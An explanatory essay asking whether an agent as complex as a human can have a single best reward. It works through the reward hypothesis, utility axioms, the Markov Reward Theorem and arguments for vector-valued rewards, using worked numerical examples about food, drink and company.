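# Whether agents as complex as humans can have a single best reward

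## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Economics, psychology, neuroscience and machine learning all use models in which an agent (a person, an animal or a program that perceives its situation and acts in it) behaves as though it were maximising a single quantity. Economists call that quantity utility. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, it goes by the name of reward, and neuroscientists have borrowed much of that vocabulary to describe how brains learn. Researchers disagree about whether such models fit a creature as complicated as a human being. One line of criticism holds that a human could not have a single best reward to aim at. In its shortest form it runs:

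1. Reward signals are bounded: a nerve cell can fire only so fast, and the concentration of a chemical in the brain can rise only so high.
2. Reward has several dimensions: food, warmth and company meet different needs, and more of one does not make up for lack of another.
3. Several neurotransmitter systems carry reward (neurotransmitters are the chemicals by which nerve cells pass on signals; dopamine, serotonin and the brain's own opioids are examples).
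4. Therefore no single non-trivial state or course of life maximises reward for such an agent.
5. Therefore a model in which the agent maximises one utility function is a poor model of it.

Each step needs its own test. The upper limit on reward signals and the number of systems that carry them are questions for physiology, step 4 is a mathematical claim, and step 5 is a claim about what makes a model good or bad. The argument also has gaps between its steps.

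A reward with a ceiling can still have a best state, just as an exam marked out of a hundred has a top mark. But a ceiling can produce ties. If a nerve cell already fires as fast as it can, a better meal cannot make it fire faster, and two quite different lives might end up with the same top score. The agent would then have many optima instead of one.

When reward has several dimensions, there may be no single best option. Suppose a quiet evening offers 8 units of food reward and 2 of company, while a sociable evening offers 3 of food and 6 of company. Neither is better on both dimensions. Each is therefore a maximal option, one that no alternative beats, but neither is an optimum, which has to be at least as good as every alternative. Any rule for weighing food against company would give an optimum. If the two count equally, the quiet evening wins by 10 to 9; if company counts double, the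 sociable one wins by 15 to 12. So step 4 depends on whether the agent has such a rule. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue against a single reward but concede that having many drives does not defeat the single-reward model, because a fixed function can combine the drives into one number. They object instead that drives take the form of limits to stay within rather than amounts to increase.

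The number of chemicals that carry reward signals is even weaker evidence of how many rewards an agent has, because several chemicals can carry one reward and one chemical can carry several.

Step 5 also has a gap, because a consistent ranking can have no top option. Suppose someone always wants one more year of life but values each extra year half as much as the year before. If there is no limit to how long a life could be, her utility function is bounded but she has no best outcome, since one more year is always better. She can still choose the longest life on offer. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a related remark from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, that an agent can try to maximise a quantity without the quantity ever reaching its maximum. To reach step 5, a critic therefore has to show that no useful utility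 function reproduces the agent's preferences, not just that the agent has no best outcome.

### Four meanings of "the best reward"

A reward signal is a quantity that an agent receives or produces internally and that drives its learning. In a program it is a number, and in an animal it is a pattern of neural activity. Drinking a glass of water when thirsty causes a reward signal, but the water itself is not one. "The best reward" might mean the highest value this signal reaches at any instant. A 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner gives some idea of what pursuing that alone would look like. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes how a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward centre of its brain.

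It might instead mean the largest lifetime return. The return is the total reward gathered over time, often with later rewards counting for less. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the standard formula,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now contributes 8.1. A return belongs to one particular course of events, luck included.

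A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. The same policy can, by chance, lead to much reward or little, so Skalse and colleagues score a policy by its expected return, which is the average return over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Abel and colleagues note that every Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next situation and the next reward depend only on the present situation and action, has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness, though several policies may tie for best. This result holds when the numbers of situations and actions are finite, and it assumes that reward is already a single number.

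Lastly, the phrase might mean the outcome that ranks highest in the agent's preferences. A preference relation specifies, for pairs of options, which one the agent likes at least as much as the other, and its definition doesn't involve reward.

These four can differ on an ordinary evening. A woman leaves work hungry, thirsty and lonely. A nearby kiosk sells cold drinks and sandwiches. Her first swallow of a drink would give her the strongest momentary signal of the night, say 9 on an invented scale, but the pleasure would then fade to nothing. Dinner with a friend across town would give her 4 an hour for four hours. No moment of it would match the first swallow, but its return would be larger, at 16 in all.

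But the friend is home only half the time, and if the woman crosses town and finds the door locked, the kiosk will have shut before she can get back. Going without calling first may bring her 16, but it is worth only 8 on average, less than the 9 she can count on at the corner. She would do better to telephone, go if the friend answers, and buy the cold drink if not, which averages 12.5. In this sense, only a rule for choosing what to do can be best, not a particular reward such as a drink or dinner.

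Or she may do none of these things, because her sister has had bad news and she would rather sit with her than eat, even though she expects a worse evening by every measure discussed so far. She then most prefers an outcome that does not rank highest by her reward signals. Comforting her sister may in fact be more rewarding than dinner, but that would have to be discovered by studying her nervous system, because it does not follow from the fact that she went.

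The invented numbers would also change over time. Once she has drunk, a second bottle is worth very little to her. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues start from the fact that animals change their preferences among kinds of reward as they become hungry or thirsty. They propose that a simple circuit in the basal ganglia, an evolutionarily old part of the brain, learns about the kinds of reward available and then combines them according to the state of the body. If so, we can't say which reward is best for her without specifying the state of her body.

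### Preferences and utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes an agent prefers get higher numbers. The function describes the agent's preferences and need not exist anywhere in the agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences can be described this way when outcomes are uncertain. Their theory is about lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) restates the theory's four conditions, or axioms, with examples about apples, bananas and chocolate. The same conditions apply to the woman leaving work, who prefers dinner to a sandwich and a sandwich to plain water.

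- *Completeness*: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Asked to choose between dinner and her sister, she may call it a tie, but she may not hold that the two cannot be compared.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes one option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third. Since dinner beats the sandwich and the sandwich beats water, dinner has to beat water.
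- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which of them she prefers. Because she prefers dinner to a sandwich, she also prefers a coin toss between dinner and water to a coin toss between a sandwich and water.
- *Continuity*: if an option falls between two others in her ranking, some gamble on those two is exactly as good to her as the option in between. A 60% chance of dinner, with water otherwise, might be just as good as a sandwich for certain.

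According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. In the last example's break-even gamble, the sandwich was as good as a 60% chance of dinner and a 40% chance of water. If dinner has a utility of 1 and water has a utility of 0, the sandwich must have a utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

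The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every number by 50 and add 20, dinner becomes 70, the sandwich 50 and water 20. The gamble is still worth as much as the sandwich, since 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. Preferences therefore determine utility except for its scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers to the same temperatures. It makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another on such a scale, and there is no natural conversion from utility to the firing rate of a nerve cell.

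This matters for the premise about bounded reward. No change of scale turns a bounded utility function into an unbounded one, so boundedness is a real property of an agent's preferences, but it would show in the gambles she accepts. If her utility is bounded, there is some chance of winning so small that she would not give up her sandwich for it, however large the prize. A limit on dopamine might help explain such choices, but it would not establish that she makes them.

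Critics of the single-utility model mostly dispute its axioms. The premise about several dimensions bears especially on completeness. Abel and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, ask what common scale anyone could use to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. Hamidi and Deacon also reject independence for goals that require keeping a risk below a limit. A separate dispute is whether an agent must obey the axioms to avoid money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave the agent worse off by its own standards.

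### Trivial optima

The claim in step 4 is only that no *non-trivial* optimum exists. The qualification is needed because it is easy to get an optimum of some kind, for example by making the reward flat. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected return. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, so it has eight possible policies. If the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3, the best policy is to clean all of them, for a total of 6. If each room is worth 0, all eight policies tie, and cleaning nothing is as optimal as cleaning every room. A constant reward has the same effect in an endless task. With a reward of 5 at every step and γ at 0.9, every policy returns 50.

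*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives a procedure that searches for a Markov reward (a reward that depends only on the latest step) that reproduces a given ranking of policies. A flat reward of zero everywhere would otherwise count as a solution, so the procedure rules it out by requiring a minimum gap between any two policies that are not meant to tie.

The other easy way is to fit the utility function to whatever the agent does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. If its utility is defined as 1 when it does what it in fact does in each situation, the creature is a perfect maximiser. The woman leaving work also maximises a function like this, whether she visits her sister or throws her sandwich at a pigeon. Unlike a flat reward, the fitted function singles out one way of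 behaving, but it gets that behaviour from the record of what happened, so it cannot predict anything and no observation could count against it.

Many utility functions fall between those that merely fit behaviour and those that are informative about it, and the dispute over humans is largely about these intermediate cases. The essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* observes that people seek food when hungry and stop when sated, which makes them hard to read as maximisers of a fixed utility function. A footnote addresses this by letting the function depend on the state of the body as well as the outside world, or on the whole history of states. A function that includes hunger can still make predictions, because a hungry person tomorrow is enough like a hungry person today. Including the whole history weakens prediction much more, because no two histories of a life are quite the same, and a function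 that is free to treat each one differently can fit any behaviour. The more an account of human utility needs that freedom, the less it can predict, as with the twitching creature.

### Four views

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Someone who holds it can accept steps 1 to 3 but deny that step 4 follows.

Hamidi and Deacon are among those who think that several rewards do not reduce to one. They reply that converting some goals to a single number loses something essential, whatever rule is used.

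A different objection starts from the body, which keeps temperature, blood sugar and much else near a set point. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* presents the view that reward is bounded and regulated. On this view, most biological needs can be met by having enough of something, after which having more is no better.

The remaining view is that reward changes what an agent is disposed to do but need not become what the agent wants. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* cites Vladimir Mikulik's slogan for this, "Utility ≠ Reward", when discussing programs that learn without an explicit model of the world. The goals these programs end up with may or may not match the reward that trained them. If the same is true of people, a proof that some best reward exists would not show that anyone is trying to get it.

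## The view that one number is enough

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Sutton suggested that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number rather than a list. The hypothesis covers raising a child as much as winning at chess, but it is only a claim about how we can describe such goals, not about whether or how anyone achieves them.

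"Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, made the bolder claim that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximise reward. On this view, a fox has sharp hearing because it helps the fox get more food. One can accept either claim without the other. Someone might grant that a reward could express any human goal, yet doubt that an agent could learn a language from that reward alone. Someone else might think that pursuing reward explains human intelligence but that people's current goals do not reduce to reward.

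TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim about intelligence so vague that it was almost meaningless, and criticized Silver and his co-authors for repeating it instead of offering evidence. The hypothesis about goals is less open to that criticism because it can be stated precisely enough to prove things about it. It is also the only one of the two that bears on whether a human could have a single best reward.

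Silver and his co-authors argued that a single reward can account for the many things people want. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to their paper, quotes their remark that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. Silver's group knew of learning methods that treat several objectives separately, but regarded these as solutions to special cases and preferred a general method that maximises one total.

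Bowling and colleagues mention an engineer designing a driverless taxi to run between an airport and a university, which has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose she weights these by giving the taxi 1 point for each minute it saves, taking off 2 for each unit of energy and taking off 500 for a near miss. A faster route saves 6 minutes, uses 2 extra units of energy and adds a 1% chance of a near miss. It scores 6 − 4 − 5 = −3, so the taxi should take the slower road. All three objectives still affect the result, but the engineer has had to decide that a near miss is as bad as 500 lost minutes.

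An engineer can choose such weights for a taxi. A person's weights, if she has any, are something we would have to find out.

### From preferences to rewards

To determine when a goal fits the hypothesis, Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference relation and work out which preferences a reward can reproduce. The agent's preferences are over histories, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did at each step, and over lotteries whose prizes are histories. The goal doesn't refer to the agent's surroundings, so the woman leaving work may prefer an evening that her town cannot supply. A policy and the surroundings together produce a lottery over histories. She prefers one policy to another if, from some point in time onwards, she always prefers the lottery it produces.

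If these preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, there is a utility function u over histories, and a reward of a sort follows at once. Let h be the history so far and t the next step. The reward for t is the utility that it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t means h followed by t. When we add up these rewards along a history, the utility of each intermediate stage appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. If the empty history has a utility of 0, what remains is the utility of the whole history. The total reward therefore ranks everything exactly as the agent does.

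Take the woman at the kiosk, thirsty and hungry, with time for two purchases. Suppose her utilities are as follows.

| History | Utility | Reward for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | – |
| Drink | 6 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Drink, then another drink | 7 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| Drink, then sandwich | 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The rewards add up correctly, to 7 for two drinks and 10 for a drink and a sandwich. But the same bottle earns 6 the first time and 1 the second, so its reward depends on what came before. That is easy to keep track of over two steps, though over a lifetime the reward for the next step might depend on everything that has happened to her. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Sutton calls the signal *received* in his hypothesis, which suggests that the agent can get it from its present experience. That requires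 a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

It takes a fifth axiom to guarantee one. Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference. Suppose an agent prefers history A to history B, and we put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the strength of the preference to change by a factor γ(t), somewhere between 0 and 1, that depends on t alone and not on what A and B are. A ranking may seem to contain no information about strength, but lotteries supply it. The axiom reads

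[1/(1+γ)] (t·A) + [γ/(1+γ)] B ∼ [1/(1+γ)] (t·B) + [γ/(1+γ)] A,

where ∼ means that the agent is indifferent and γ is short for γ(t).

Let A be dinner, worth 10 to the woman, let B be a sandwich, worth 4, and let t be half an hour's wait that is worth nothing in itself. If γ is 1, the odds are even, and she is indifferent between two coin tosses. In one, heads means a wait and then dinner, and tails means a sandwich now. In the other, heads means a wait and then a sandwich, and tails means dinner now. Heads means a wait in both, and she doesn't mind which meal it delays. If γ is 0.9, she does mind, because the wait takes 1 off the value of dinner and only 0.4 off the sandwich. She is then indifferent only if the chance of heads rises to 10 in 19. At those odds, the gambles are worth (10 × 9 + 9 × 4)/19 and (10 × 3.6 + 9 × 10)/19, which both equal 126/19, or about 6.6.

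In terms of utility, the axiom means that u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t on its own. For any history h we get

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

According to the Markov Reward Theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ make the equation true. The reward is unique except for its scale. The preferences also determine the discount, which can differ from step to step. For example, if nothing that happens after the woman boards the last train home counts towards her evening, γ is 0 for that step.

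The equation makes it simple to value a sequence. If γ is always 0.9, a drink followed by a sandwich is worth 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6, and a sandwich followed by a drink is worth 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, so she should drink first.

The utilities in the table, however, do not fit, because the first drink reverses her preference between a second drink and a sandwich. If a drink is always worth 6, two drinks come to 7 only if γ after a drink is 1/6, while a drink and a sandwich come to 10 only if it is 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that, apart from capping γ at 1, adding their fifth axiom to the other four is equivalent to requiring that earlier steps never change which of two continuations an agent prefers.

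The woman can feel whether she is thirsty, so her thirst is part of what she observes at each step. We can therefore fix the problem by treating "drink while thirsty" and "drink while not thirsty" as different steps, with rewards of 6 and 1. If the sandwich gets 4 and γ is 1, every figure in the table comes out right. So the fact that needs fade as we meet them is no objection to a single reward, as long as the agent's present observations include the state of its needs.

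Some goals depend on past events that the description of the present situation leaves out. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that wants a high total but dislikes variation. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, with no variance. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average does best by choosing the opposite, which requires remembering what it received. We can fix this by adding the earlier result to the description of the present situation. We can always make a fix of this kind, but the description gets longer each time.

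Psychologists have long known that people's choices break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms; Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many cases. Bowling and colleagues reply that an agent's goals are distinct from what it does to pursue them, so people may have orderly goals and pursue them badly. That is fair, but if disorderly choices are not evidence against an orderly goal, then orderly choices are weaker evidence for one, and we need some other way to find out what a person's goals are.

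They reply similarly to people who want to keep several rewards separate. A list of rewards can express goals that a single number cannot, such as going as fast as possible while keeping risk under a limit, but each of these goals breaks at least one of the axioms. That could be a reason to reject the goals or to reject the axioms.

### Why a best policy exists

If reward is a single number and γ is fixed below 1, every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy, which contradicts step 4 of the critics' argument. An optimal policy is at least as good as every other, whichever situation the agent starts in. It can be deterministic (without randomness) and stationary, meaning that it makes the same choice whenever the same situation comes up. Abel and colleagues trace the result to work by Richard Bellman in the 1950s and David Blackwell in the 1960s.

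The proof starts from the value of a situation s, which is the return an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. These values have to satisfy

V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of the next situation).

Suppose two different sets of values both satisfied this equation, and the biggest gap between them in any situation were 8. The immediate rewards are the same in both, so the two sets can differ only through the value of the next situation, and γ shrinks that difference. With γ at 0.5, the biggest gap could be no more than 4, which contradicts the gap of 8. The same reasoning rules out any gap, so only one set of values satisfies the equation. We can calculate these values by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly, because the error shrinks each time for the same reason. A policy that always takes an action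 with the largest value is optimal.

For example, a man may be either hungry or fed. When he is hungry, he can cook or buy a meal, and either gives him a reward of 4 and leaves him fed. He can also skip the meal, which gives 0 and leaves him hungry. When he is fed, he rests, which gives 1, and he is hungry again at the next step. With γ at 0.5, being hungry has a value of 6 and being fed has a value of 4, because 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 and 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. Skipping a meal is worth only 0.5 × 6 = 3, so he should eat whenever he is hungry, but cooking and buying are equally good. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that all optimal policies share the same values for every action, and that any policy that takes only the highest-valued actions is optimal. The man therefore acts optimally whether he always cooks, alternates between cooking and buying, or chooses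 by tossing a coin.

The best value is therefore unique even when several policies achieve it. If the critics mean that no single course of life beats all others, they may well be right, and someone who thinks one number is enough can agree. If they mean that no course of life is at least as good as every other, they have to reject at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

The ceiling on reward helps the theorem by limiting returns, so critics can't use it as an objection. If no reward exceeds 4 and the discount factor γ is 0.5, no return can exceed 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which is 8. The assumption of finiteness is more open to objection, since someone who can always add another year of life has no best choice even if her utility is bounded. But she can get as close to the bound as she likes, so she loses very little by not having a best choice.

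Abel and colleagues are concerned instead that the theorem has encouraged researchers to think of learning as a search that ends when the agent finds the optimal policy. They would rather study agents that keep adapting, which seems a better description of a person whose work, friends and town keep changing. If so, knowing that an optimal policy exists does little to explain how such a person learns.

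### Whether the representation is too cheap

One can accept all this and still object that finding a reward that fits an agent tells us almost nothing about it. Skalse and Abate show that such a reward is easy to construct for any deterministic, stationary policy. The reward is 0 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 when it does anything else. The policy then has a return of 0, and any departure from it makes the return negative. Under this kind of reward, even a man who turns left at every corner for no reason is acting optimally. Skalse and Abate conclude that if a reward expresses a goal merely by making the desired policy optimal, the question of what rewards can express is rather trivial.

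Some preferences fail even that lenient test. Suppose someone likes variety and wants to walk home by whichever route, the canal or the high street, she didn't take that morning. No reward that depends only on where she is and which way she turns can express this, because each route would need to have a higher reward than the other. A Markov reward also can't make it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal chances, since if that mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

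Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter test, in which a reward has to rank all policies as the goal does. They reason that nobody finds the best policy in a complicated world, so it matters how the reward ranks the others. The reward made of 0s and −1s ranks them badly. If the woman's habit is to go to the nearest kiosk, this reward penalises a step towards another kiosk exactly as much as a step into the canal. Under the stricter test, most ways of trading off several rewards cannot be expressed as one Markov reward.

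Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, made a broader version of the objection. Skalse and Abate's construction covers only behaviour that depends on the present situation. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Shah let utility depend on whole histories, so that any behaviour can have a fitted utility function like the twitching creature's. This accommodates both the walker who likes variety and preferences that appear circular. If someone swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple, we can say that she prefers having an apple after those swaps to having one before.

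An essay in reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but says it misses the fact that treating objects as maximisers is a good way to predict only some of them. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code by hand, but it is much quicker to ask what we would do if we wanted to win. This shortcut doesn't help with a machine that only twitches. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the machine perfectly, and one that modelled it as maximising something would be longer and no more accurate. According to the essay, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as a maximiser.

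Shah answered that this proves too much, because some of his relatives understand their laptops best by supposing that the laptops want things. But his example mainly counts against judging a description by how convenient it is for a particular person. An engineer can predict a laptop better without mentioning wants, but nobody can yet predict a person better from her nerve cells than from what she is trying to do.

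Sutton's own view of goals is close to the essay's. In *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, Matuschak reports that Sutton borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps us understand its behaviour. If "well thought of" in the reward hypothesis is also meant in this sense, then the hypothesis requires more than some function that fits.

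A simple utility function over outcomes can meet that requirement. Suppose we say that the woman wants a cold drink soon and would rather not pay much for it. We would then expect her to take another street if workmen close her usual one, and to try the supermarket if the kiosk doubles its prices. If she did neither, we would have been wrong.

The Markov Reward Theorem helps show how much we can predict from a utility function. Suppose a person's evening consists of ten steps, each of one of three kinds, so that there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible evenings. The first four axioms allow a separate utility for each evening. If the fifth also holds, a reward and a discount for each kind of step determine all the utilities. We could then estimate those six numbers from a few short evenings and use them to predict how she would rank the long ones, which is a useful prediction because it could easily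 turn out to be wrong.

The repairs described earlier reduce the risk. If we distinguish steps by whether she is thirsty and whether she is hungry, three kinds of step become twelve. If we also record which way she came to work and how much she has enjoyed the evening so far, there are many more kinds. In the extreme, every step of her life is a different kind, and Shah's objection applies again. So whether one number is enough for a human depends largely on how much of her past we have to include in her present situation before her preferences fit, which the theorem does not determine.

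Abel and colleagues take a similarly moderate position. The reward hypothesis is the third "dogma" of their title, but they say it doesn't really deserve the name, because Sutton meant it to organise people's thinking about goals. They object that researchers now take it for granted. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes that the goal obeys all five axioms, and should ask whether it does. They would like researchers to keep using other ways of describing goals, including logical conditions and goals with no fixed end, and they regard preferences as only one way to describe a goal.

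One of their examples is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. When offered either a million for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. When offered either an 11% chance of a million or a 10% chance of five million, many of the same people choose the chance of five million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u(one million) is greater than 0.10 × u(five million), and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function over sums of money allows both choices.

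A defender of the single number could say that ending up with nothing is worse for someone who turned down a certain million, and so is a different outcome. That may be true of many people, since people do feel regret. But this again makes the past part of the outcome's description, which is worth doing only if the same regret helps predict their other choices.

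## The view that several rewards do not reduce to one

Peter Vamplew and eleven colleagues wrote *Scalar reward is not enough* in reply to Silver's group. They accept that intelligent agents may be maximising reward, but deny that the reward can be a single number. They instead propose a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective, and some rule for choosing between lists.

Silver's group had argued that a general method will also solve the special cases. Vamplew and his colleagues answer that the single number is the special case, because it is a list of length one. A method that works on lists also works on single numbers, but an agent that keeps only a list's total cannot recover the items. Suppose juice scores 5 for water and 1 for food, and stew scores 1 for water and 5 for food. An agent that has recorded only a total of 6 for each will not know which to look for when it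 is next thirsty, whereas an agent that has kept the lists can choose juice at once. That is a good reason for an animal to learn about food and water separately. But the animal may still have a best choice on a particular evening, because it can weight the items by its present thirst and add them up.

### Several objectives at every level

Vamplew and his colleagues think that evolution has one objective, reproductive fitness, but has produced organisms with many objectives. Animals seek food, water, sex and company, and this usually leads to offspring even if they have no idea of reproduction as a goal. Vamplew and his colleagues describe humans on at least five levels and find several objectives on each. Some levels concern the brain's chemistry and anatomy, which need separate evidence, and the others concern behaviour and psychology.

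At the level of behaviour, the group points to primary reinforcers, which an animal finds rewarding without having learned to. Food is one, but it covers many objectives because an animal needs many nutrients. Even salt alone activates taste receptors, internal signals that accompany eating, and detectors that monitor the concentration of the blood. At the level of psychology, the group lists moral objectives such as equality, avoiding harm, respect for authority and group loyalty. It adds ten life values that Shalom Schwartz and colleagues identified across cultures, including benevolence, security, hedonism and autonomy.

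Most of this evidence shows that people have several objectives, which those who favour a single number already accept. The three salt signals all help to keep one quantity at the right level, so counting signals overstates the number of objectives. The group calls the moral and life objectives "irreducible and irreconcilable", but a list of values can't establish that. To establish it, we would need to know what people do when values such as equality and loyalty conflict. Schwartz's values also differ in how much they matter to different people, which is compatible with each person having a set of weights.

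One of the group's arguments is that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. As it stands, this doesn't follow, because a single reward could deal with both by falling by 100 a minute for a burning hand and by 1 a minute for an empty stomach.

A better version of the argument uses a result by Silviu Pitis and colleagues, described by Skalse and Abate, about an agent that adds up several rewards but discounts them at different rates. Suppose relief from pain is worth 10 and loses half its value for each hour of delay, while a meal is worth 6 and loses a tenth. Someone who can have only one of them now should take the relief. If the choice is two hours away, the relief is worth 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 now and the meal 6 × 0.81 = 4.86, so the best plan made now is to take the meal. The right choice therefore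 depends on when it comes, even if nothing else differs. A Markov reward with one fixed discount can't produce this, because it always has a stationary optimal policy. The agent still has a single utility function over whole histories, which is the sum of its two discounted totals.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

The group's main formal objection concerns weights. In a hypothetical example, three policies yield different amounts of food and water over a lifetime: A yields 10 units of food and no water, B yields 10 units of water and no food, and C yields 4 units of each. Most people would choose C, since A and B are fatal.

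No sensible weighting of food and water ranks option C first. Option A provides 10 units of food, B provides 10 units of water, and C provides 4 units of each. If food has weight f and water has weight w, A scores 10f, B scores 10w and C scores 4(f + w). The average of the scores for A and B is 5(f + w), so at least one of them scores that much or more. C can come first only if f + w is negative, in which case the agent would rather have less of at least one of the two goods.

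None of the three policies is better than another on both objectives, so all are on the Pareto front for this set. The front consists of the options that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. C is in a dent in the front because it falls short of the straight line from A to B, which passes through 5 of each. If C yielded 6 of each, equal weights would select it by 12 to 10. Vamplew and his colleagues note that no linear weighting favours options in such dents, and in a 2023 summary they cite 1997 work by Indraneel Das and John Dennis on this drawback of weighted sums.

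Skalse and Abate's first theorem concerns goals that depend only on the expected totals of several rewards. If a single Markov reward ranks all policies as such a goal does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. So if no weighted sum gives the goal's ranking, no other Markov reward does either.

The proof starts from how often a policy leads the agent to take each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that situation and adding the results gives the policy's expected return. The returns for food, water and the proposed single reward are all calculated this way from the same frequencies, so all three are linear in them. If two policies have the same food and water returns, the goal ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal returns too, even if their frequencies differ.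 The single reward's return therefore depends only on the food and water returns. Because all three are linear, it must be a fixed multiple of the food return plus a fixed multiple of the water return, apart from a possible constant.

Skalse and Abate compare this to a theorem about groups that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each member of a group has a utility function, and so does the group as a whole. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever both give each member the same expected utility, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the reward version, hunger and thirst take the place of the members.

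The theorem rules out three familiar kinds of goal, except in special cases.

- A *lexicographic* goal puts one reward first, as a dictionary puts the first letter first. It ranks policies by food and uses water only to break exact ties.
- A *worst-case* goal ranks policies by whichever total is smaller.
- A *threshold* goal counts how many totals reach a target, or maximises one total on condition that another reaches its target.

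The exceptions arise when the second reward makes no difference. For example, if no policy yields less water than food, the worst-case goal is just to maximise food.

If the agent tosses a coin at the start of its life to choose between A and B, it gets an average of 5 food and 5 water, as the table shows.

| Goal | A | B | C | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food plus water | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
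| Smaller of the two average totals | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Number of average totals that reach 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the smaller total in each life | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Under a weighted sum, the toss always scores halfway between A and B, as in the first row. In the second and third rows, the toss scores higher than both A and B, so no weighted sum can match those rows.

Even so, the theorem is a limited objection to a single best reward. It is about ranking all policies, so a single reward could still make C the best one. Skalse and Abate's reward of 0s and −1s does so, although it contains no information about food or water. The theorem also holds the description of each situation fixed. If the agent could observe its running totals of food and water, those totals would be part of the situation, and a reward could depend on them.

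### Averages and lives

The coin toss gives more food and more water than C on average, but nobody who tosses the coin gets 5 of each. Half of those who toss it die of thirst and the other half starve.

Whether that matters depends on whose goal it is. Suppose two people toss a coin for jobs and share what they bring home. One brings 10 food and the other 10 water, so each has 5 of both, which is better than if both had chosen C. Skalse and Abate define their worst-case goal by average totals, so the toss scores 5 and C scores 4. But the average doesn't help someone who lives alone and only once. That person would do better to take the smaller total within each possible life and then average over lives, which gives 4 for C and 0 for the toss, as the last row of the table shows.

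This second goal has a single utility function, whose value for any history is the smaller of the two totals. Ranking every lottery by its expected utility gives preferences that obey all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but no Markov reward reproduces these preferences. If two drinks and no food are worth 0, a drink must earn a reward of 0, and by the same reasoning so must a meal. A drink and a meal together would then be worth 0, when they should be worth 1. The difference formula from Bowling and colleagues does give a reward that works, in which a drink earns 1 if the agent has had less water than food so far and 0 otherwise. This reward depends on running totals, though a real animal may learn much of what it needs to know about them from its hunger and thirst.

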